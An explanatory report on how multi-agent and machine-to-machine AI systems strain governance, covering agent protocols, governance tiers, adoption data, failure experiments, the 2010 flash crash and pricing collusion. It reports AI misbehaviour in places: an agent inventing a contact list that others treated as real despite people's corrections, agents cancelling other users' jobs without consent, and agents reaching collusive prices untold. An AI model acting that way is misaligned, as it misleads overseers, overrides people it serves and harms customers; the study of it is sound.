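# How multi-agent and machine-to-machine AI systems change what governance must cover

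## What agents and machine-to-machine calls are

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by repeatedly planning, acting through other software and observing the result. Companies now use agents to write code, answer customers and buy goods. To do this work, an agent sends requests to other programs, some of which are agents working for someone else. A machine-to-machine call is a request that one software system sends to another and that is answered before any person has read the request. A multi-agent system is a group of two or more agents that can each affect what another does or knows.

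AI governance is the set of laws, standards and company practices meant to keep AI systems safe and hold someone responsible for them. Much of it developed around a single model or product whose output a person reads before deciding what to do. Machine-to-machine activity often has no such person, and it may involve several companies, none of which controls the whole system. How well do human review, identity and liability work in these systems, and what must replace them where they fail?

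### The agent loop

Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On its own, such a model only produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how the user carries out the model's suggested steps by hand, one after another, while the model infers what happened because it cannot see the results.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, describes two pieces of software that turn a model into an agent. The harness runs a loop that translates the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back in as new input. The scaffold gives the model access to tools and services, such as a memory, a web browser or a company database. The loop runs without stopping for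 approval unless the deployer, the person or organisation that puts the agent to work, builds checkpoints into the harness that halt it until somebody agrees.

Suppose a shop uses an agent to keep its shelves full. The model first outputs a step to check the stock of kettles. The harness sends that query to the stock database, which returns 140, and then adds the number to the model's input. The model then outputs another step, perhaps to look up last month's sales. If the sales system returns an error, the next step may be to try a different source. Nobody wrote this sequence beforehand, which makes agents useful but also makes it hard to list in advance everything that one might do. Calling such a sequence a "plan" is a convenience. Reid and colleagues use the word to mean output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it, without implying understanding or intent.

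### How one system calls another

Programs have called one another for decades. A service opens some of its functions to other software through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that the service will answer, each in a prescribed form. The caller usually attaches an access token, which is a string of characters. Like a hotel key card, the token works for whoever holds it, and its issuer can limit what it gives access to and for how long. Passing on authority is more complicated when one agent acts for another that is itself acting for a third.

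Every API has its own conventions, though, and a model that has to use hundreds of them needs something common. In 2024 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this purpose. The project's announcement of the current version, Model Context Protocol (2026), includes a sample request. Adapted to a credit check, and shortened, such a call looks like this:

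```
POST /mcp
Authorization: Bearer (access token)
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: credit_score

{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "credit_score",
            "arguments": {"company": "Example Stores",
                          "amount": 46200}}}
```

The upper lines are headers, and the part in braces is the body. The token goes in the headers, as it does in the sample booking request that the software company Arcade published. Since July 2026 the tool's name must appear there too, so a company can route its agents' traffic through a gateway that permits or refuses calls by tool name without reading the body. The receiving server must reject any call in which the headers and body don't match. Each request also carries the name and version of the calling program, which identify the software but not the party it is running for.

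MCP connects an agent to a tool. A separate protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets an agent hand a whole piece of work to another agent. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for programmers, traces most of the protocol's design to the assumption that the agent at the other end is opaque. The caller gets a description of that agent, a task number and a series of status reports, but never learns which model the agent runs on, what tools it has or what its plan is.

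### One order, message by message

A retailer wants 2,000 kettles. One of its buyers instructs a purchasing agent to get them for at most £24 each, delivered by 1 March. The retailer is this agent's principal, the organisation on whose behalf it acts. The counterparty is a supplier with its own sales agent. The sales agent calls a credit-scoring service before it offers credit, and a payment service later settles the order. The firms and figures are invented, but the messages follow the current versions of A2A and MCP. The command names are those listed for A2A by the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts both protocols.

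1. The purchasing agent fetches the supplier's agent card, a small file at a fixed web address. The card lists what the sales agent can do, where to reach it and how a caller must authenticate.
2. The purchasing agent sends a message (the command is SendMessage) with the product, the quantity and the date.
3. The sales agent opens a task, gives it a number and reports its state, "submitted" and then "working". The purchasing agent can check on the task with GetTask or withdraw it with CancelTask.
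4. The sales agent sends the MCP call shown above to the credit-scoring service, using the supplier's token, and receives a score. None of this is visible from the retailer's side.
5. The delivery address is missing, so the task moves to "input required". The purchasing agent supplies the address in a second message under the same task number.
6. The sales agent returns a quote of £23.10 per kettle, payable in 30 days. A2A's term for such a result is an artifact. The task moves to "completed", and any further message to it produces an error.
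7. The harness feeds the quote to the purchasing agent's model. The price is under the limit, so the agent places the order, which opens a new task.
8. Once the supplier's side has accepted, the purchasing agent calls the payment service with a token that permits payments. The service may hold the call and request a confirmation, in which case the agent's software repeats the call with the answer attached.

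The buyer set the limits at the start and read none of the messages that followed. The payment service cannot verify from the final call alone that a person confirmed the purchase. Model Context Protocol describes the confirmation as something a tool needs from the user, but the service receives only a repeated call with an answer in it. The retailer's records will contain the quote but no mention of the credit score that helped determine it.

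### From fixed rules to agents that meet

People use the word "automation" for all of this, and it covers at least four arrangements that call for different rules.

Conventional automation could also have ordered the kettles. An engineer writes a rule that whenever stock falls below 200, the system orders 2,000 more at list price. Nobody reads those messages either, but anyone who reads the rule knows what the system will do. Reid and colleagues stress that AI agents differ in their generality. A language-model agent can take on tasks and situations for which nobody wrote a rule. Having a loop doesn't quite set an agent apart, since, as they point out, rule-based systems, chess engines and self-driving cars have loops as well.

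The shop's agent with its stock database is an example of a single agent using tools. The order of its steps varies between runs, but it calls only ordinary software that returns a known kind of result, and one deployer is in charge of the agent.

A coordinating agent may also split a job among several others, so that one watches stock, another compares suppliers and another drafts orders. Coding products already run worker agents in parallel this way. Many customer-service systems look similar on a diagram but work much more simply. A router passes the query and the entire context to a specialist agent, and often only one agent is active at a time.

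Some interacting agents act for different principals, as the purchasing agent and the sales agent do. Their firms want different prices, and neither firm can inspect or switch off the other's software. Failures can then arise from how the two agents interact, even when each works as designed.

A firm can become part of a multi-agent system without changing its own software. Reid and colleagues warn deployers about systems built to deal with humans. If a customer sends an agent to the firm's help desk, the resulting multi-agent system includes an agent the firm does not control. Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages. For example, two assistants that work for different employees can make conflicting changes to a shared calendar or document.

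### Three governance tiers

Because it matters so much who controls which agent, Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much common governance binds the interacting agents. They call the three tiers singular governance, federated governance and open environments.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. If the retailer runs the stock agent, the comparison agent and the ordering agent itself, it has every available control, including setting their permissions, reading all their logs and stopping any of them. The Australian telecoms company Telstra has run a trial of this kind, in which agents detect a network outage and move critical applications to healthy hardware.

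Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept common rules. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the government's summary of the study, compares this with a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because a shared framework covers them. The participants can write the framework together, or a mediating party such as an online marketplace can impose it. The kettle order belongs here if the retailer and supplier have a standing agreement. Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits. The suppliers' side is still human, but Reid and colleagues regard agents on both sides as a near-term extension. Each organisation can act on its own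 agents, while whoever runs the framework can act on the interactions between agents through contract terms and shared systems for identity or monitoring.

In open environments, no authority oversees the parties. For example, the purchasing agent may find a cheap supplier on the web that nobody at the retailer has heard of, or a stranger's agent may contact the retailer's help desk without logging in. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, a firm can respond in two ways. It can give its agent few tools, narrow goals and tight limits, and trust nobody. Or it can adopt voluntary standards and have its agent deal only with others that verifiably meet them, which depends on identity registers and reputation systems that hardly exist yet. The deployer can take measures on its own agent alone, but anything beyond that requires collective action.

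The scheme's strength is that its tiers do not depend on the technology. The eight messages of the kettle order could be identical with or without a standing contract, yet the retailer's means of redress would be quite different. The scheme is weaker on how an organisation enters a tier. Reid and colleagues hold that this happens through the organisation's own decisions about deployment, which is hard to reconcile with their warning about customers' agents that turn up at a service meant for people. The retailer chose to have a help desk, but not who or what would write to it. Reid and colleagues also leave out dealings between two consumers' agents, an omission that mattered less in August 2026 than it does now.

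### What AI rules covered before agents

Lawmakers and standards bodies had mainly written rules for models, products and decisions about individuals. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places transparency and evaluation duties on companies that supply general-purpose models. It also sorts AI systems by risk and sets stricter requirements for those inside regulated products. Courts have dealt with decisions about individuals in cases such as *Mobley v. Workday*, where an American judge in 2024 allowed a discrimination suit over automated screening of job applicants to proceed. In 2023, the US standards agency NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

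*Governance & Regulation*, part of an online survey of research on agents, describes most of these rules as made for systems that take an input, return an output and leave the decision to a human. This slightly oversimplifies, since product rules also cover AI inside machines, where the output takes effect without a human decision. The survey's more specific criticism of the AI Act is more convincing. The Act's risk levels suit a system with a settled purpose, but an agent's risk depends on the tools, instructions and setting its deployer gives it. The same coding agent poses little risk in a sealed test environment and more when it has access to email and bank accounts.

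### How far deployment has gone

Large firms have taken up agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in one or more business functions, a stage beyond experiments and pilots, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Shares within any one function were much lower, with IT highest at 12% and supply chain management, where a purchasing agent would sit, at about 5%. The figures rely on respondents' accounts of their own employers, and these percentages don't show whether the agents interact with one another.

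Official statistics are even less helpful. In June 2026 the ONS, the British statistics office, found that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI, up from about 12% in late 2023. Its categories include language models, image processing and robotics, but it has no separate category for agents.

The best evidence on connections between agents is qualitative. Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups, and found that as of mid-2026 organisations had many agents but rarely coordinated them deliberately. Staff used agents internally for work that a person could review or a program could check, most obviously coding, where errors surface quickly. For external-facing work, firms limited agents to narrow, high-volume jobs, such as extracting data from submitted documents. These findings are a snapshot from a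 modest sample (the acknowledgements name ten people for industry consultation), and Reid and colleagues present them as such. The findings fit the McKinsey figures, in which most functions at most firms have no agents at scale to connect.

Support for agent protocols has spread further than their use. Model Context Protocol puts downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month, and Ghumare counts more than 150 organisations that support A2A. Downloads are a poor proxy for use because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, and an organisation can support a protocol without sending much over it. One company's figure measures use more directly. At honeycomb.io, whose director of AI strategy contributed a comment to the MCP announcement, agents now make nearly 20% of all interactive queries in a month.

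Consumers have moved faster than firms since then. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT that can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, within the accounts the user has connected. On 2 December, the company extended them from its $100-a-month subscribers to those who pay $20, and opened them to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Meta's rival agent, Muse, is free for most people. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

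The number of accounts overstates use. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cited internal data showing that, a few weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people gave the agent at least one instruction a week. Later in October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that about a quarter of those who had set Muse up used it daily, according to *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), which also reported that many buyers were spending more than $200 at a time. Even on the lower count, millions of people have an agent that can approach a shop, an airline or an insurer for them. Those businesses may never have decided to deal with agents.

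Some of these agents will also serve more than one party's interests. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta intends to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. The shopper is the agent's principal, but Meta will earn its money from the seller.

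## Why safe agents can form an unsafe system

Companies mostly test AI agents one at a time, although many of those agents will meet others in use. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey by researchers at universities and AI companies, argue that this misses a whole class of risks, and Reid and colleagues agree. The argument for governing more than the single agent has four steps:

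1. Agents that share a setting affect one another.
2. Some failures exist only in the interaction between agents.
3. Testing each agent alone cannot reveal those failures.
4. So somebody must govern the interacting system as well as the agents in it.

### Objections to each step

Agents in a shared setting affect one another almost by definition, but sceptics can question how often this matters. If a firm's agents never met any others, rules about interaction would add work without any benefit. But no firm fully controls whether its agents meet others, since its customers can send agents of their own.

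It is harder to show that some failures arise only from the interaction between agents. Reid and colleagues concede that many supposed multi-agent failures are ordinary mistakes by one agent that others pass along. They cite Barrak's study of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic, which found that a flawed initial plan was the strongest single predictor of failure. In another study they cite, miscoordination between agents accounted for only about a third of failures.

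Still, the argument needs only some failures of this kind, and Hammond and colleagues give a clear example. They trained one copy of the model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. In 40 simulated encounters, the two specialised models failed to clear a path 31 times. Unspecialised models failed twice. Each specialised driver followed its own rules correctly, so a search for a faulty driver would have found none. The models are old and the set-up is artificial, but the logic does not depend on either.

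Could tests of single agents reveal such failures? *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which they could not. Groups of nine agents requested shared resources and could complete up to eight jobs. The researchers added a number to each agent's prompt. In one condition all nine members of a group saw the same number, and in the other each saw a different one. Across the experiment the two conditions used exactly the same set of prompts, dealt out differently among the groups. With a model labelled Sol, groups that saw different numbers completed 7.25 jobs on average, against 5.12 for groups with a common number. Yet the share of requests for the option labelled A was almost the same, 158 and 160 out of 216. Anyone who examined the agents one by one would have seen no difference. (The remedy isn't universal.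 Another model, Haiku, chose A in every condition.)

Adding simulated counterparties to the test of a single agent is sensible, but the test then covers an interaction, and its result depends on which counterparties the tester picks. Tests of individual models are still useful. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, list cascading failures among the effects that nobody can predict from the model alone. They want to keep rules for models and add other kinds of governance.

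The most familiar objection is that agents need only the controls organisations already use to manage imperfect people: limits on what each role may do, separation of duties so that whoever initiates a payment cannot also approve it, audit trails and supplier vetting. Reid and colleagues accept much of this and advise firms to extend these practices to agents instead of reinventing them, but they argue that some of the assumptions behind the practices fail. Agents act so fast that a failure can spread before anyone can step in. A company can start many instances from one specification, and a flaw in it then appears in all of them, which doesn't happen with employees who think independently. An agent's identity may also be transient, so the threat of dismissal or liability does not deter it.

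The point about identical copies is the strongest. Employees share manuals and training too, but no employer has had ten thousand staff with exactly the same blind spot. Speed distinguishes agents from an office, though not from a stock exchange. Transient identity seems the weakest point, because the company that deploys an agent can be threatened with liability instead, and Reid and colleagues themselves want an identifiable party to answer for each agent. Separation of duties, moreover, is a rule about how duties are divided among several people, so no employee can comply with it alone. Anyone who recommends it for agents has therefore accepted that somebody must govern the system, and disputes only how much of that governance has to be new.

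### Miscoordination, conflict, cascade and correlated failure

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the agents' objectives. Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same objective but fail to align their behaviour to achieve it. Having the same objective means having identical preferences over outcomes, as two agents do when they win or lose a prize as a team, but not when each wants the prize for itself. The most likely setting is one principal deploying several agents on one job.

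Conflict covers agents whose objectives differ but overlap. It means any outcome that is not on the Pareto frontier, or in plain words, any outcome where an available alternative would have left somebody better off and nobody worse off. War fits this definition, and so does a failed sale. Suppose the retailer would pay up to £24 for a kettle and the supplier would accept £22, but each agent holds out for more and the talks end. Both firms lose, without any hostility. Better models may reduce miscoordination, as Hammond and colleagues expect, but they warn that greater capability could make conflict worse, because the incentives to hold out remain. (Their other category is collusion, where agents cooperate that ought to compete.)

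Cascades and correlated failures can occur whatever the agents' objectives are. A cascade is an error that grows or spreads as it passes from one agent to the next. To measure one, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and checked after each rewrite how many factual questions the model could still answer from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, though no single rewrite did much damage and the average loss was roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers.

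Something similar happened outside the laboratory in 2025, in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and a file system. Reid and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3, while organising an event with three other agents, invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name. Agents that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

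A correlated failure occurs when several agents fail together because of a shared cause, such as the same underlying model or training data. This can happen even if the agents never communicate. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to matter because few companies can afford to train the best models, so many agents may run on the same few models.

### Fifty hand-offs

Suppose a job passes through fifty hand-offs, each 99% reliable. If one failure spoils the job and the failures are independent, the chance that everything goes right is

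0.99 × 0.99 × … × 0.99 = 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 60%. With ten hand-offs it would be 90%, and with a hundred, 37%. To get the chain of fifty back up to 99%, each hand-off would have to be about 99.98% reliable. A test that passes every agent at 99% therefore says little about a long chain of them. The sum assumes that nobody downstream repairs anything, which is a little pessimistic, but Reid and colleagues report that in Barrak's pipeline the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

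Independence is the more doubtful assumption. It means that one agent's success doesn't change the probability that the next will succeed. If the agents are copies of one model and get the same kinds of input right and wrong, their results are strongly correlated. This doesn't necessarily make a chain less reliable on average. If all fifty agents succeed or fail together, the chain is 99% reliable, compared with 60% if they are independent.

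Checking is much less effective when reviewers share the same blind spots. Three independent reviewers who each miss one error in a hundred will all miss the same error once in a million cases. If their blind spots are identical, they will all miss it once in a hundred, so the second and third reviewers add nothing. Similarity also makes failures happen together. If a thousand shops use independent agents that each fail on 1% of days, about ten shops have trouble on any given day. If the agents are perfect copies facing the same conditions, all thousand shops fail together on one day in a hundred, on average, and none fail on the other days. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but with identical agents a payment service or an insurer has to plan for a thousand simultaneous failures instead of about ten.

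Real agents fall somewhere in between, because the same model can give different answers and its instances see different inputs. But even different models are far from independent. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, which found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong options would match a third of the time. Accepting an answer because two models agree on it is therefore a weaker check than it looks, and using models from different companies only partly fixes this. The phantom list in the AI Village spread among agents from several companies.

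Shared information can also push agents toward the same choice. In the route-choice experiment in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), travel time averaged about 96 minutes in all-agent groups, 61 minutes in mixed groups with five agents, and 71 minutes in mixed groups with fifteen. When there were many agents, most of the delay fell on them. In the groups with fifteen, agents averaged 80 minutes and people 44.

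### A team that catches fewer sick patients

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of nine on the same job, with every agent running the same model. The team had a project manager, who divided the work into eight modules, and eight coders, who could not communicate directly with one another. The researchers ran this comparison with five of Anthropic's models, typically about 30 times for each model and arrangement.

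In one task the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which in this scenario was always fatal if missed. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 a patient and discharge $500. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 or less. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Catching 95% of cases means treating at least 27 patients, and that alone costs $108,000, or $1,080 per patient averaged over all 100.

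Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did, but the size of the gap depended on the model. It was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models don't always make worse teams, though. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A buyer therefore can't predict how a team will behave on a new task from how the model behaves alone, or even from how a team of its copies behaves on another task.

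Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others, which is familiar from studies of human bystanders. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. They then calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the plain team remained after accounting for those three behaviours.

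| Arrangement | Advantage over the plain team, in points | Advantage left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead is one coder who is responsible for the safety of the whole program and can change anybody's module. The safety document lists the safety requirements, and the manager writes it before dividing the work. The document seems to help in a different way from the lead. It does not lead the agents to test more, but it appears to make them write each module more cautiously. The two together were the most reliable remedy, including in the worst tenth of runs. Group chat helped in some cases, though its average gain could be due to chance. Having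 agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

The calculation shows an association, which does not prove that the three behaviours cause the gap. In the news task, they consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model, Opus 4.7. The researchers also treated the single agent's compromise between cost and safety as the right one. That is a judgement, though it is easy to agree with when the alternative is missing cases of sepsis. All five models come from one company. In a further set of ten consulting jobs, some ethically dubious, such as getting round sanctions, the gap was clear with Opus 4.1 but smaller with the other models.

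The coders weren't misbehaving in any ordinary sense. Developers train agents to stay within their assigned tasks, and a coder that rewrote other agents' modules whenever it detected a problem would cause other accidents. The safety lead works because someone has both the job of dealing with such problems and permission to do it. Human organisations routinely use both safety leads and peer review, but peer review failed here, so the result only partly supports managing agents like employees.

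### One agent each, or one for everybody

Unlike the nine agents, which had a common employer, the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) act for different people and draw on one resource. The paper compared a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user, with teams in which each user has a separate agent. Only some of the teams could exchange messages. The study used 77 scenarios in four environments and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

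In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI jobs, and the budget was always too small. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and the budget was 100 million. In the second environment, four programmers' agents competed to get software fixes tested and merged before a deadline. The third was a fully booked clinic that could see urgent patients only if somebody moved a routine appointment and rebooked that patient. The table gives results for two Claude models, with teams that could exchange messages.

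| Environment and measure | Coordinator: Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 | One agent per user: Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared budget: value of finished jobs, as % of the best possible | 64 / 32 | 30 / 12 |
| Software fixes: value merged in time, as % of the best possible | 92 / 93 | 81 / 78 |
| Clinic: % of urgent cases booked in time with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3 / 74.2 | 70.5 / 65.3 |

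In the fourth environment, groups of users placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one user in each group made a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. Without messages, teams almost completely failed to honour it or stay within the shared budget.

The causes differed. With the shared budget, many agents did nothing, especially in larger teams. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. With the food orders and trips, the special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late. Another agent or user had sent it in at least 94% of cases, but it was in the model's input when the agent committed in only 47 to 67%. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could send messages did worse than those that could not (69.5% against 81.0% on the episodes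 both ran), so adding communication does not reliably fix the problem.

Paliskara and colleagues found a different remedy in each environment. In the clinic, giving every agent three standing instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's. The most important instruction was not to divert an urgent patient to an alternative such as a waiting list. For the food orders and trips, putting one agent in charge of checkout did no better than rerunning the failed cases. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed cases with Opus 5, compared with 46% for a rerun alone. For the shared budget, a lead told to rank jobs by value beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight, but not in groups of sixteen.

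The clinic case complicates the argument that somebody must govern the system. The failure appeared only when the agents worked side by side, but changing each agent's instructions fixed it. Governing a system may often mean testing it as a whole and then fixing the individual agents, provided that somebody can give instructions to all of them. Paliskara and colleagues point out that systems that arise on their own may have no team lead. Agents that belong to strangers may also lack a common rulebook.

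The study's comparison measures how much worse the group does with separate agents, but it is not advice to use one agent for everybody. A single coordinator sees every user's request, and a retailer and its supplier would never agree to that. Some users might gladly accept a lower group score to keep their own agents. A high group score can also hide a wrong to one member. In the budget environment, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario.

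### What simulations can show

In both experiments, the researchers kept the model and the task constant, changed how the agents were organised, and repeated each arrangement, usually 20 or 30 times. When the results differ by 30 points, the organisation is the obvious explanation. Records of real deployments could hardly support that kind of causal claim. One good simulation is also enough to prove that a failure is possible.

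The study does not measure how often this happens in practice. The researchers wrote scarcity into the scenarios, with goals that exclude each other, budgets below demand and a full calendar, so a firm whose agents seldom compete would see less trouble. A single run also leaves out much of what restrains people who share a resource for years, such as reputation and the anger of colleagues. Paliskara and colleagues add that they did not check the models' judgements about consent against human ones, although they took the main results directly from the logs. Few outsiders can repeat the work, because one pass through 74 of the scenarios with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

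### The flash crash of 2010

The best-known failure of interacting programs in a real market predates language-model agents. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, according to Hammond and colleagues. Two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, found that the crash started when a trader set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to hedge an existing position, according to a summary in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The trader's program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

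That rule is harmless as long as volume reflects real demand. That afternoon, high-frequency trading programs, which usually hold positions only briefly, began to buy contracts and resell them to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official description of this as a "hot potato" effect. Every resale counted as volume. In an invented example, if 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the selling program offers 900 in the next. If the other programs then pass the same contracts around until the volume for a minute reaches 20,000, it offers 1,800, although no new buyer has appeared. Meanwhile, arbitrage traders, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. The futures lost about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44 alone.

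Apparently none of the programs malfunctioned. The selling program followed its rule. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined transaction records for the day of the crash and the three days before it, and found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. Themis Trading's blog on market structure quotes a later paper by Professor Menkveld as saying that the crash "cannot be attributed to a single agent".

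That verdict needs qualifying. A rule that ignores price is careless, and testing the selling program in a simulated falling market might well have exposed the problem. CFTC (2016) announced that Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in Britain, had admitted to manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May. He also pleaded guilty to spoofing, or placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. The crash was therefore not an accident among entirely innocent parties, although the loop between volume and selling would work without such orders.

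The flash crash differs from a failure among language-model agents in several ways. An investigator can read a trading program's rule, and the one that mattered most in 2010 fits in a sentence, but a language-model agent has no such rule. The contracts traded on an exchange that recorded every transaction, whereas in the kettle order each firm has only its own records. The exchanges could also undo some of the damage by cancelling trades, but a firm cannot cancel an email once the recipient has read it. The exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*, and soon adopted automatic trading halts.

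In some respects, language-model agents should be safer than the trading programs of 2010. They usually take seconds per step rather than fractions of a millisecond, and they can ask each other what is going on, which the selling program could not do. But the trading programs belonged to many firms with their own strategies. Hammond and colleagues note that such a crash can happen when traders respond to the same signal in similar ways, and that the danger could grow greatly if a few models made the decisions for vast numbers of seemingly different agents.

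## Collusion that nobody instructed

Suppose two suppliers sell kettles to the same retailers, and each uses an agent to set its prices every morning. After a few months both charge £24, although either could charge £20 and still make a profit. If the two sales directors had agreed to charge £24, they would have broken competition law in most countries. If their agents reached that price by reacting to each other's prices, probably nobody has broken the law, but the retailers pay just as much.

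### Agreements, parallel prices and shared tools

Competition law mostly permits high prices but prohibits rivals from agreeing on them. In the US, courts applying the Sherman Act look for a conscious commitment to a common scheme. In the UK, the Chapter I prohibition in the Competition Act 1998 covers agreements and concerted practices, in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of facing the uncertainty of competition. A supplier that tells a rival its prices for next month may be taking part in a concerted practice even if neither firm promises anything.

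Parallel pricing means that sellers' prices match or move together, often for an innocent reason such as a rise in the cost of steel. Tacit collusion is the narrower case in which each seller, without communicating with the others, keeps its price high because it expects them to retaliate if it cuts. It can harm customers as much as a cartel would, but on its own it is generally legal.

Rivals may also take their prices from a common supplier's tool. Each may simply like the tool, but if it pools their confidential data, they are exchanging information through a middleman, which lawyers call a hub-and-spoke arrangement. Software can also carry out a traditional cartel agreement. *AI and collusion* (2026), an article by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, describes a 2016 case in which two online poster sellers made a plainly illegal agreement not to undercut each other on Amazon and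 used pricing software to implement it.

Competition law relies on emails and meetings as evidence of a shared plan because people find it hard to reach and keep a joint price without communicating. But an agent can reach the same price by trial and error, or because its model infers from the economics in its training data that a price war would hurt both sides. Reid and colleagues use "colluding", like "planning", only to describe behaviour and its effects. Competition law is concerned mainly with whether there was an agreement, so it can punish one that never raised a price and leave a high price untouched if nobody agreed to it.

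### A repeated pricing game

A simple game shows why high prices can last without any agreement between suppliers. In each round, two suppliers each either price high or compete. If both price high, each earns 10. If both compete, each earns 5. A supplier that undercuts a rival who is still pricing high takes most of the customers and earns 16 that round. The rival competes from then on, so the undercutter earns 5 in every later round.

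If the two met only once, each would undercut, since 16 is more than 10. Repetition puts later profits at stake. Let δ (delta) be the weight a supplier gives to the next round relative to the current one. It is below 1 because money later is worth less than money now, and because there may be no next round. Profit two rounds away has the weight δ², and so on. A supplier that always prices high earns in total

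10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ)

and one that undercuts now earns

16 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 16 + 5δ / (1 − δ)

High prices hold if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives

10 ≥ 16(1 − δ) + 5δ = 16 − 11δ

so 11δ must be at least 6, and δ at least 6/11, or about 0.55. Undercutting brings in an extra 6 now and costs 5 in every later round, and a supplier that cares enough about those later rounds will not do it.

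| Weight on the next round (δ) | Total from pricing high | Total from undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 21 |
| 6/11 | 22 | 22 |
| 0.60 | 25 | 23.5 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 111 |

The threat to compete for ever is credible as long as a supplier sells very little when it alone charges the high price, because neither supplier then gains by returning to that price by itself once both are competing.

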